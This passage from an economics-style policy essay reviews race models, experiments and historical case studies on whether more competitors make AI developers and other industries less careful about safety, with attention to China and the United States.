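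Frontier AI is probably closest to the bottom row. Developers release models often, and outsiders test and rank them within days, so each company has a fair idea of where the others stand. It knows less about the models its rivals have not released.

Enmity matters as well as the number of teams, because it determines how much a team has to lose by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. With three firms, public capabilities, μ = 0.5 and enmity e = 1, the probability of disaster is 87.5%. If each firm pledges half of its windfall to causes it likes fairly well, so that it finds the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formulas give a probability of 80% with the same number of firms, and pledging the whole windfall would remove the incentive to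 race.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the Armstrong model, a team's capability does not depend on how many rivals it has. Real developers compete for chips, money and researchers, so a new firm may leave less for the rest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes this scarcity in its model. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that equal or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety.

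If more firms share a fixed total of industry resources, each firm puts a larger part of its share into speed. The industry as a whole becomes faster, and the conditional catastrophe risk rises. This is the probability of disaster given that someone builds the technology, so the increase is not just a result of AGI arriving sooner.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, because the danger outweighs the prize. The firms race even then. In an article from their policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm believes its rivals will cause a disaster with a probability of 30%, and that its own entry would raise this to 31%. Staying out would reduce the risk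 by only one percentage point, and the firm would give up any chance of the prize. Its managers could therefore have a reason to continue even if they sincerely wanted everyone to stop.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on conditional catastrophe risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend on both safety and capability. It follows that above the critical number, extra resources make the technology more dangerous.

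Subsidies such as cheap land and start-up capital increase the number of firms, as they did in Chinese shipbuilding. If they push an industry past the critical number, giving every firm computing vouchers would raise the conditional risk as well as the speed of development. The same vouchers could lower the conditional risk if a government supported only a few developers. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

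The critical number is a feature of the model, though, not an estimate for any country, so it cannot show whether China has too many frontier developers or whether the United States has few enough. The assumption of a fixed pool also fits some resources better than others. China's supply of advanced chips is close to fixed, but its funding for AI is not, because each province that backs a new company adds capital that might not otherwise have gone into AI.

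### The hazard externality and the contest prize

A developer with rivals has two reasons to go too fast. It ignores the part of the danger that falls on others (the hazard externality), and it may win a larger share of the market by overtaking its rivals (the contest prize). Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much each contributes to the excess speed.

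The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. It puts another 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A faster lab reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them.

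Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard. The "value of a month", V, is the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes when a lab slows its research. A lab delays only if V is high enough, and Gan calls the required level its hurdle. The derivation is short:

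1. One of N equal labs considers a month's delay. Its own work accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the delay reduces the total by V/N.
2. The delay costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later.
3. The delay also reduces its chance of winning. The winner gets a prize Π, and every surviving lab keeps a business worth B. The letter κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. Starting from equal chances, the month costs the lab a fraction κ × (N−1)/N × Π/(Π+NB) of its expected payoff.
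4. The lab accepts the delay if the reduction in hazard is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB).

If all the labs had to move together, they would accept the delay whenever V was at least r, because they would count the whole hazard and no lab would lose its place. The difference between the two hurdles is the hazard externality, (N−1)r, plus the contest part, κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB).

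Gan sets the discount rate at 0.25% a month, the prize at three times B, and κ at 0.075. At that κ, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three when all three labs are level.

| Labs | Nr (% a month) | Contest part (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
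|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing in the last three columns, because four labs already put everything except the 5% for safety into capability research.

The probabilities are illustrative. Gan assumes the 75% for three labs, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would devote half their computing power to research. The model itself produces the difference between the rows, which depends heavily on κ. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would face a 49% probability of catastrophe, slightly less than two labs do in the table. In this scenario, halving the importance of a head start therefore helps about as much as removing a competitor.

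The contest part is 15 times as large as the hazard externality in the three-lab case, but the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates reacts more strongly to any reward for speed. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common pace. If the hazard externality goes first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. With a starting probability of catastrophe of 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the more important of the two. (Immediate publication of every research finding would remove both forces in this model, since no lab could get ahead.)

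In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the paper most relevant to whether rivals can agree to slow down, models two firms that can change speed at any time.

Some modellers think that developers ignore the danger when they decide how fast to go. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a two-player model, even an enormous catastrophe deters neither player, because it lowers both players' payoffs in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In Gan's model, a larger danger slows the labs because each lab's speed affects its own chance of survival. The assumption that the risk cancels seems too strong for a leading developer, whose decisions noticeably change the total risk. It is more plausible for a small company that believes others will build the same thing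 anyway.

### Two rivals as the worst case

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. The paper starts from the fear during the Second World War that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that had been possible, the number of countries working on a bomb would have mattered little, because a single explosion above the critical size would have ignited it.

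In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player exceeds a critical level that nobody knows, a catastrophe leaves every player with a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and the winner gets π while the losers get 0. Each player's chance of winning depends on the players' strengths, each raised to the power α, so a small advantage is nearly decisive when α is high.

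The player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk, so tighter restrictions don't make any other player safer. The other players can loosen theirs to the same level and improve their chances of winning without adding risk. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who values the prize most.

That player will stop loosening the restrictions only where the following condition holds:

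(N−1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

The left side is the pull of the contest, adjusted for what the player would lose in a catastrophe. On the right, ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restrictions become 1% looser. A smaller number on the left allows a safer equilibrium. With π = 0.5 and α = 2, the calculation is:

- **Two players:** 1/4 × 1/1.25 = 0.20.
- **Three players:** 2/9 × 1/1.167 = 0.19.
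- **Ten players:** 9/100 × 1/1.05 = 0.086.

If risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, these values correspond to catastrophe probabilities of about 17%, 16% and 8%. As Polborn notes, the danger to each player's own life does not shrink when there are more players. But a small improvement is less likely to win a contest against nine others than against one, so players gain less from taking the risk.

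The comparison covers only the safest equilibrium, but maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too. The result also requires π to be no more than 1. At π = 1, a player would be indifferent between certain survival without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and the catastrophe. Polborn considers this limit mild, since almost nobody would accept such a bet. That is reasonable for a person facing death, but less obvious for a company, whose owners may compare a vast fortune with the loss of their investment.

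### Why Gan and Polborn disagree

One change to Gan's model removes much of the conflict. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. A new lab therefore makes every existing lab less dangerous, and each lab ignores a larger part of the total. Gan also models a version where each lab has its own fixed hazard, equal to a third of the industry's hazard in the three-lab case. The contest part of the hurdle then rises from 6.8% a month with two labs to a peak of 7.5% with three, before falling to 7.2% with four and 6.8% with five.

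With the hazard per lab fixed in this way, the contest part depends on the number of rivals through exactly the same expression as in Polborn's condition. Let π stand for the prize divided by what a firm keeps if it survives without winning, which is Π/B in Gan's notation. In both models the pull of the contest is proportional to

(N−1)/N × π/(N+π)

This expression reaches its maximum at N = 1 + √(1+π). Gan assumes a prize of three times B, which puts the peak at three labs. Polborn assumes a prize of at most 1, which makes two the worst whole number of rivals. A peak at five rivals would require a prize worth 15 times what a loser keeps, and a peak at twelve would require 120 times. In Gan's main version, the hurdle keeps rising as N grows because the same expression is multiplied by N.

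Which version fits better depends on how the new competitor arises. If regulators split one company into two and divided its computers between them, each half might well be less dangerous than the whole, as in Gan's main version. If a province funds another frontier developer, the existing developers' models become no safer, so the fixed-hazard version fits better. The Chinese pattern looks more like the second case. Adding a competitor there need not make each developer more reckless, and beyond a handful of serious rivals it may make each one slightly less reckless.

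That does not make the industry as a whole safer. In Gan's fixed-hazard version, the labs' hazards add up, and total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, in the cases Gan calculated. In Polborn's model, all players face the same unknown threshold, so ten equally reckless players together are no more dangerous than one. Atmospheric ignition was a risk of this kind, because the physics was the same for every bomb. AI poses both kinds of risk. A flaw in a training method that everyone uses could appear at every company at the same level of capability, while thefts and careless releases happen at one company at a time.

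In both models, the size of the advantage that comes from leading can matter more than the number of rivals. With π = 0.1, and again assuming a straight-line risk, raising Polborn's α from 3 to 30 increases the probability of catastrophe for two players from 7% to 42%. For ten players at α = 30 it is 21%, three times the probability for two players at α = 3. An industry of many firms could therefore be safer than one of two if its leaders cannot keep their advantage. Chinese developers sell similar models at falling prices, which suggests that the prize for leading the home market is small. But they also compete with American companies abroad, where the prize may be much larger and the count of rivals should include both groups.

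### Releasing early, or letting someone else go first

The race models treat building the technology as the dangerous step. But a company also has to decide when to release what it has built, and a rival can be a reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release it immediately, or test it internally for one period and then decide. An unsafe product causes harm as soon as it is released, and the firm then withdraws it and pays part of the cost.

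In one example, internal tests are perfect and each product has a 50% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has no competitor, and an unsafe one costs the firm 1.2 in liability. A firm that releases without testing therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period. The firms would be jointly better off if both waited for the test.

Each firm also has to consider its share of the later market. Suppose a firm that releases one period earlier keeps 80% of the customers, the two products are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.5 between their risks, and the second period counts as much as the first. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, the gain from going first is then 0.11. This exceeds the loss of 0.1, so both firms release untested products whatever they expect the other to do.

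If the risks were unrelated, the gain would be 0.075. A firm would then wait if it expected its rival to wait, but release if it expected its rival to release, because they would share the market and each would lose only 0.05 in the first period. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to fear of missing out. If an early release secured only 60% of the market, with the correlation back at 0.5, the gain would be about 0.04 and both would wait. Similar products make the race worse because they are more likely to both be safe, and a head start helps only against a rival that stays in the market.

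The opposite can happen when internal tests are poor. If the products are almost identical, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe from the other's release, so each prefers the other to go first. Sometimes only one releases early, and sometimes neither does, even though they would earn more together if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging by the firms' joint profit. Where the possible harm to society is large, they find that it is usually best if nobody releases in the first period, so this waiting may be good for everyone else.

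Developers slightly behind the frontier can use this strategy by watching what goes wrong with the leader's model before they release a similar one. But this only helps if the harm is visible and limited. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can stop the damage by withdrawing an unsafe product, which is true of a faulty online service but not of a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Their formal model also includes only two firms. With ten, each firm would have more rivals to learn from and more to beat, and it is not clear which effect would be stronger.

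Making firms pay for harm solves only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues calculate that the private interest of a firm with no competitor matches society's if its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the consumers' benefit, with everything measured in units of the firm's profit. If the harm is 10 and the consumers' benefit is 4, the right liability is 2. With a competitor, both firms can still release too early at this level of liability, because neither wants to lose its place in the market.

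### When buyers can see the safety

In all these models, caution puts a company at a disadvantage against its rivals. For many ordinary failures, though, caution is an advantage, because customers avoid a product that embarrasses them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot insults a customer or gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers a fine or damage to its reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can spend money on additional safety training.

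Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, which is a gain for that agency but not for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, this effect grows with the number of firms. If there are two firms and their products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each firm's reward for reducing accident costs is a third larger than the industry's. With ten firms, it is four times the industry's.

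But ten firms would not necessarily each spend more than two would, because each of the ten sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent and less profit to protect. In the same example, a firm's own reward for reducing its accident costs falls by more than half when the number of firms rises from two to ten. The supplier, however, has more reason to invest when it has more customers, because one improvement to its model benefits all of them. The total safety training behind each product can therefore fall and then rise as the number of agencies grows.

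The businesses competing in this model use AI rather than develop it. In an appendix, Tsoy considers several suppliers and finds that if switching is costly for customers, more suppliers would reduce fees but leave safety investment roughly unchanged. This result doesn't support the idea that a price war between developers improves safety, or the idea that it worsens it.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency notices when a chatbot invents a refund policy, but it can't tell whether a developer's next model is slightly more likely to escape human control, and it has little reason to pay extra to prevent that. A crowded market could therefore produce reliable chatbots and still neglect the dangers that worry Gan and Polborn. Progress on everyday errors would be poor evidence that the same companies were working to prevent rare disasters.

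### Subsidies for safety and a cautious public developer

A government could subsidize safety instead of entry or computing power. In Tsoy's model, such a subsidy always increases total safety investment if it goes to the right company. The money should go to the businesses that use the AI if they do their own safety training, but if they rely entirely on the supplier, it should go there instead.

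Racing reduces the benefit of safety requirements. Gan calculates what happens if three racing labs must each spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. Their models become safer at any given speed, so the labs speed up, raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, a large improvement but a smaller one than if the labs had kept to their old speed. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs also speed up, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

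A subsidy for safety is also hard to keep separate from a subsidy for speed. If a city pays for a company's safety tests, the company can use the computing power it would have spent on them for training instead. The subsidy then adds to safety only to the extent that it funds tests the company would not have run anyway. General computing vouchers are not reserved for safety work at all.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious government AI developer can improve welfare in some circumstances, even though it adds another competitor. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to the technology and make private firms more cautious. A private company that could credibly commit to going slowly would affect its rivals similarly, though in Gan's model they slow down only partway.

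Whether a public project helps depends on which team's behavior determines the risk. In the Armstrong model only the winner's safety matters, so a careful public team makes the world safer whenever it wins. But to win, it needs enough extra skill to make up for its caution, so the government would have to fund it generously. In Polborn's model the most reckless player determines the risk, so a cautious public team would reduce its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, unless the others also held back.

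A cautious public developer of the kind Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind would need a mandate to put safety before speed, and a budget that did not depend on beating its rivals to market. Most state-backed AI companies in China are not like this, since local officials mainly want investment and tax revenue from them.

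## What has competition done to safety where it has been measured?

The formal models have to assume how developers respond to rivals. Evidence on how people and companies actually respond comes from laboratory games, industries where regulators changed the amount of competition, and investigations of disasters. None of it comes from inside a frontier AI developer, so its relevance to AI depends on whether the same mechanisms operate there.

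### An AI race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Each player also earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

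The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players share them. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finishes behind always keeps the points earned during the rounds.

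The rules create a strong temptation, which is clearest in a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The table gives a player's average earnings.

| Behaviour | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe, against a rival who is always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

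Choosing Unsafe in a single round is enough to win the whole prize instead of half of it, and adds little risk even in the 90% group. But if the rival responds by choosing Unsafe too, both can end up with far less than if they had stayed safe.

The 340 people who completed the experiment chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices, and it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

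The rival's last move did predict Unsafe play. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had done so (1.8 to 2.4 times, depending on the statistical model). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed. The effect is smaller and falls just short of statistical significance in the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

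The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is even narrower because it depends on what the players had just chosen. When both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment also can't show how having a rival affects safety, because every player had exactly one. Testing that would require one group developing alone and another with several competitors. The setback also hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game leaves out the danger that real developers create for others.

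### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game, and extended it to as many as five companies. (The rules go back to a theoretical model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, which allows any number of players.) In two-player races, the models differed enormously in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds:

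| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Only two small OpenAI models played in the larger groups. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the groups grew. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

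The payoffs also change with the number of companies. The companies in a round share a fixed benefit of 4 points, and each one that develops safely gives up 1 point. If everyone plays Safe, each of three companies earns a third of a point per round, each of four earns nothing, and each of five loses 0.2. Adding companies therefore lowers the payoff from safety as well as adding rivals. GPT-5.4-nano's jump from 54% Unsafe with two companies to 84% with three may come entirely from this change in payoffs, since Pham and colleagues did not run a two-company race under the new rules.

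It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22% of cases. Instructions affected the models' choices more than the game did. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about prompting but very little about how a sixth AI company would affect the other five.

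### Rushed science

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of scientists' work in structural biology. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. The paper used these scores to measure how carefully the scientists worked.

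They estimated how important each protein looked by predicting its future citations from facts known before anyone solved it, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th. Teams were 60% more likely to race to solve the higher-ranked proteins. Scientists solved these proteins more than two months faster, but the quality of the solutions was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

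Hill and Stein checked whether work on promising proteins was worse only because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at researchers whom the government pays to map many kinds of protein, and who care much less about publishing first. Difficulty alone should have lowered the quality of this group's work on promising proteins just as much, but the drop was smaller. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists from several fields were told to imagine. Those told to imagine more said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

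The prize for winning doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though winners got more attention.

Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. The lasting damage was mostly the money wasted on this repair work, which Hill and Stein estimate at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can often repair a rushed product in the same way, by releasing a better version, but not if the first version has already caused irreversible harm.

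More teams chose to work on the important proteins partly because success would be worth more. An attractive market for AI would likewise draw in competitors and give each of them more reason to hurry, so in practice it is difficult to separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of a larger prize.

### Customers who want leniency

In vehicle emissions inspections, the customer may not want the safety that the company is supposed to provide. A driver whose engine pollutes too much still wants a certificate, even though the neighbours will breathe the exhaust.

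Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't attract drivers by charging less. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by roughly 0.1 percentage points. This increase is small relative to the average pass rate of 93%, but it means that with each extra competitor, at least one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

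Several findings suggest that competition caused the leniency. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition increased leniency more at new stations, which had few customers and a high risk of closing, than at established ones. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before.

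*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found much larger effects in Chile, because it could observe what happens when a monopoly ends. The Chilean government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area and occasionally adds one. The study used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to compare the same cars and companies before and after a competitor arrived. The new competitor raised the share of cars that passed at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected only half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to climb six months before the competitor opened, which suggests stations were already building a reputation for leniency.

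Most of the added leniency came with the first competitor. Later ones added a little more, and Barahona and colleagues find some support for the idea that beyond a certain point, additional companies might even reduce it. This also helps explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had rivals. When Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, where several companies compete, they also found that additional competitors had almost no effect.

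As a result, monitoring stations near the new competitors recorded about 20% more air pollution. Barahona and colleagues estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be if one company did all the inspections.

A monopoly is not necessarily honest. The inspectors in Chile charged fixed prices, the government could revoke their licence, and they had nothing to gain from passing a bad car once drivers had nowhere else to go. A single AI developer would still have a financial incentive to release products early.

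### Less to lose

Banks take more risks when they have less to lose. A bank with comfortable profits will usually avoid gambles that could ruin it, but if competition cuts those profits to almost nothing, it may see little reason to. Some economists argue that competition can also make banks safer, because it lowers the interest that borrowers pay, so fewer of them default.

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. They lifted these bans at different times between 1982 and 1995, often for only some of the other states. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) compared banks by their distance from the newly admitted states, because closer banks faced more new competition. It covered 446 banking groups and measured risk by how much their share prices swung and how far they fell on their worst days. Moving from the 25th to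 the 75th percentile of competition increased both by about 50%. Competition also reduced profits and pushed banks towards unfamiliar customers and business outside traditional lending.

Older evidence also links easier entry into banking with more bank failures. In the late nineteenth century, founding a national bank in an American town with more than 6,000 inhabitants required twice as much capital as in a smaller one. Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019) summarises a study of towns that crossed that threshold in the 1880 census. Where it became harder to open a bank, the existing banks' lending grew by about 20 percentage points less over the next ten years. Banks in towns with easier entry helped the local economy but were more likely to fail in a crisis. The country had no deposit insurance or central bank at the time, so these banks were not counting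 on a rescue.

Like the squeezed banks, the Chinese AI companies in a price war have thin margins. Some also have a provincial government or a wealthy parent company behind them, which softens the consequences of failure. The leading American developers are worth far more, so they have more to lose, but they would also gain more by winning. The bank studies can't show which of these incentives is stronger.

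### Cases where competition helped

Competition doesn't always have this effect. In *Competition and Bank Opacity*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2016) found that when the state bans were lifted, banks that faced more competition as a result manipulated their provisions for bad loans less and had to correct their published accounts less often. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that deregulation led banks to aim for more capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors.

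The same reforms produced more honest accounts and riskier banks. Transparency lets outsiders see a risk but reduces it only if they have a reason to care. Shareholders may accept a gamble if they keep the gains and others bear much of the loss.

English hospitals are a better example of competition improving safety itself. From 2006, the National Health Service let patients choose among hospitals for planned treatment, at prices fixed by the government and with published information about quality. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then fell more at hospitals with more competitors nearby, without any increase in spending. Patients and their doctors had some idea of which hospitals were good, and the patients bore the risk.

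The Chilean inspections included both kinds of case. Stations that faced a new competitor passed more polluting cars and more cars with mechanical faults, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers notice bad brakes, or hear about them from the inspector, and get them repaired or drive more carefully even if the car passes. Drivers have no such reason to repair a dirty exhaust. Inspections also became 26% faster, which drivers could see and liked, though this may be because they were less thorough.

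Competition therefore seems to improve safety when customers can judge a danger before they buy and would suffer from it themselves. When either condition is missing, competition tends to reward companies for neglecting the danger.

### Safety in China's crowded industries

Chinese carmakers have competed on driver assistance as well as price. In February 2025 BYD announced that it would include its God's Eye system in almost its entire range at no extra charge, even in a small car that cost 69,800 yuan. Rivals followed with similar offers. The systems steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, which advertisements for "smart driving" made easy to forget.

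On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui with its driver-assistance system on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to data Xiaomi published, the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at around 97 km/h. Three university students died.

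The authorities reacted quickly. On 16 April the industry ministry called in the carmakers, told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do, and restricted their use of software updates to test unfinished features on customers. In September it published draft compulsory safety requirements for driver assistance. That month Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s. The market regulator said the cars' motorway assistance might fail to recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations properly.

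One crash isn't enough evidence to blame the price war. American regulators found similar problems with Tesla's Autopilot, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled some two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. Tesla had led the American market for electric cars for years and had few serious rivals there. A company can oversell driver assistance without having many competitors, although when there are many, the others have a reason to copy it.

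The melamine scandal of 2008 is a clearer case of competition on something buyers couldn't see. Dairy companies bought milk from many small farmers and traders, and tested its protein content by measuring nitrogen. Some suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, so it would pass the test. Six babies died and nearly 300,000 fell ill, many with kidney stones. The government tested baby formula from 109 producers and found melamine in products from 22. Honest suppliers had higher costs than those who cheated, and neither parents nor the standard test could tell their milk apart.

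The number of producers was only part of the problem. Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, was one of the country's largest, and the government had exempted it from routine inspections as a trusted brand. It had been receiving complaints since late 2007. Official investigators found that Sanlu told the government of its home city, Shijiazhuang, in early August 2008, and that the city did not tell the province until September. Local officials had an important employer to protect, as do local governments that prop up failing solar companies. The central government abolished the inspection exemptions for food within days of the scandal becoming public.

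### Failures with few competitors

Concentrated industries have had disasters too. On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the Chinese city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The Ministry of Railways owned the trains, ran them and regulated their safety. The State Council's investigation blamed badly designed signalling equipment from a state-owned institute. After lightning damaged it, the equipment showed an occupied stretch of track as clear. The investigation also blamed the ministry for putting the equipment into service without proper review. No competitor was forcing the ministry to hurry, but it had set itself an ambitious construction programme that nobody outside the ministry had the power to slow down. The government cut the top speed of its fastest trains soon afterwards and abolished the ministry in 2013.

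Boeing's one serious rival, Airbus, announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in late 2010. Boeing responded the following year by updating its 737, as the 737 MAX, instead of designing a new aircraft. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that Boeing had added pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

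The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's 737 MAX programme under great financial pressure to save time and money. Airlines added to the pressure because they did not want to pay for simulator training for their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training turned out to be necessary, so it had a strong reason to play down the new software. The aviation regulator had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. The case combined the rush seen in structural biology with the customer pressure seen in vehicle inspections, in an industry with two main firms.

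A small number of companies can also agree to do less to prevent harm. Three German carmakers held meetings where they agreed to fit smaller tanks for the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, because larger tanks would have taken up luggage space, which customers value. For the fluid to last until the annual service, the cars had to use less of it per mile, so they emitted more pollution. A small group can coordinate more easily, as people who favour a few AI champions often point out, but it won't necessarily coordinate on more safety.

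These disasters are famous because they were so bad, and a handful of them can't show whether industries with many firms fail more often than concentrated ones. But they show that having few competitors does not prevent disasters when a company has a deadline and supervises itself.

### What carries over to AI

The inspection studies bear most directly on the number of developers. The largest change came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and in New York the effect of further competitors had faded by about the sixth. The United States has around five frontier developers and China perhaps a dozen serious ones, so both are well past the arrival of a first rival. If AI follows the same pattern, the difference in numbers would explain only a small part of any difference in how careful the two countries' companies are, though it would still matter for duplicated risk.

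Learning from accidents will be harder in AI than in cars or aviation. A car crash is visible, investigators can usually establish which car was involved and what its software did, and the number of victims is limited. Regulators could respond to the Xiaomi crash in less than three weeks because it met all these conditions. They grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. In the melamine case, about nine months passed between the first complaints and the public warning, because kidney stones in babies could not immediately be traced to one brand of formula.

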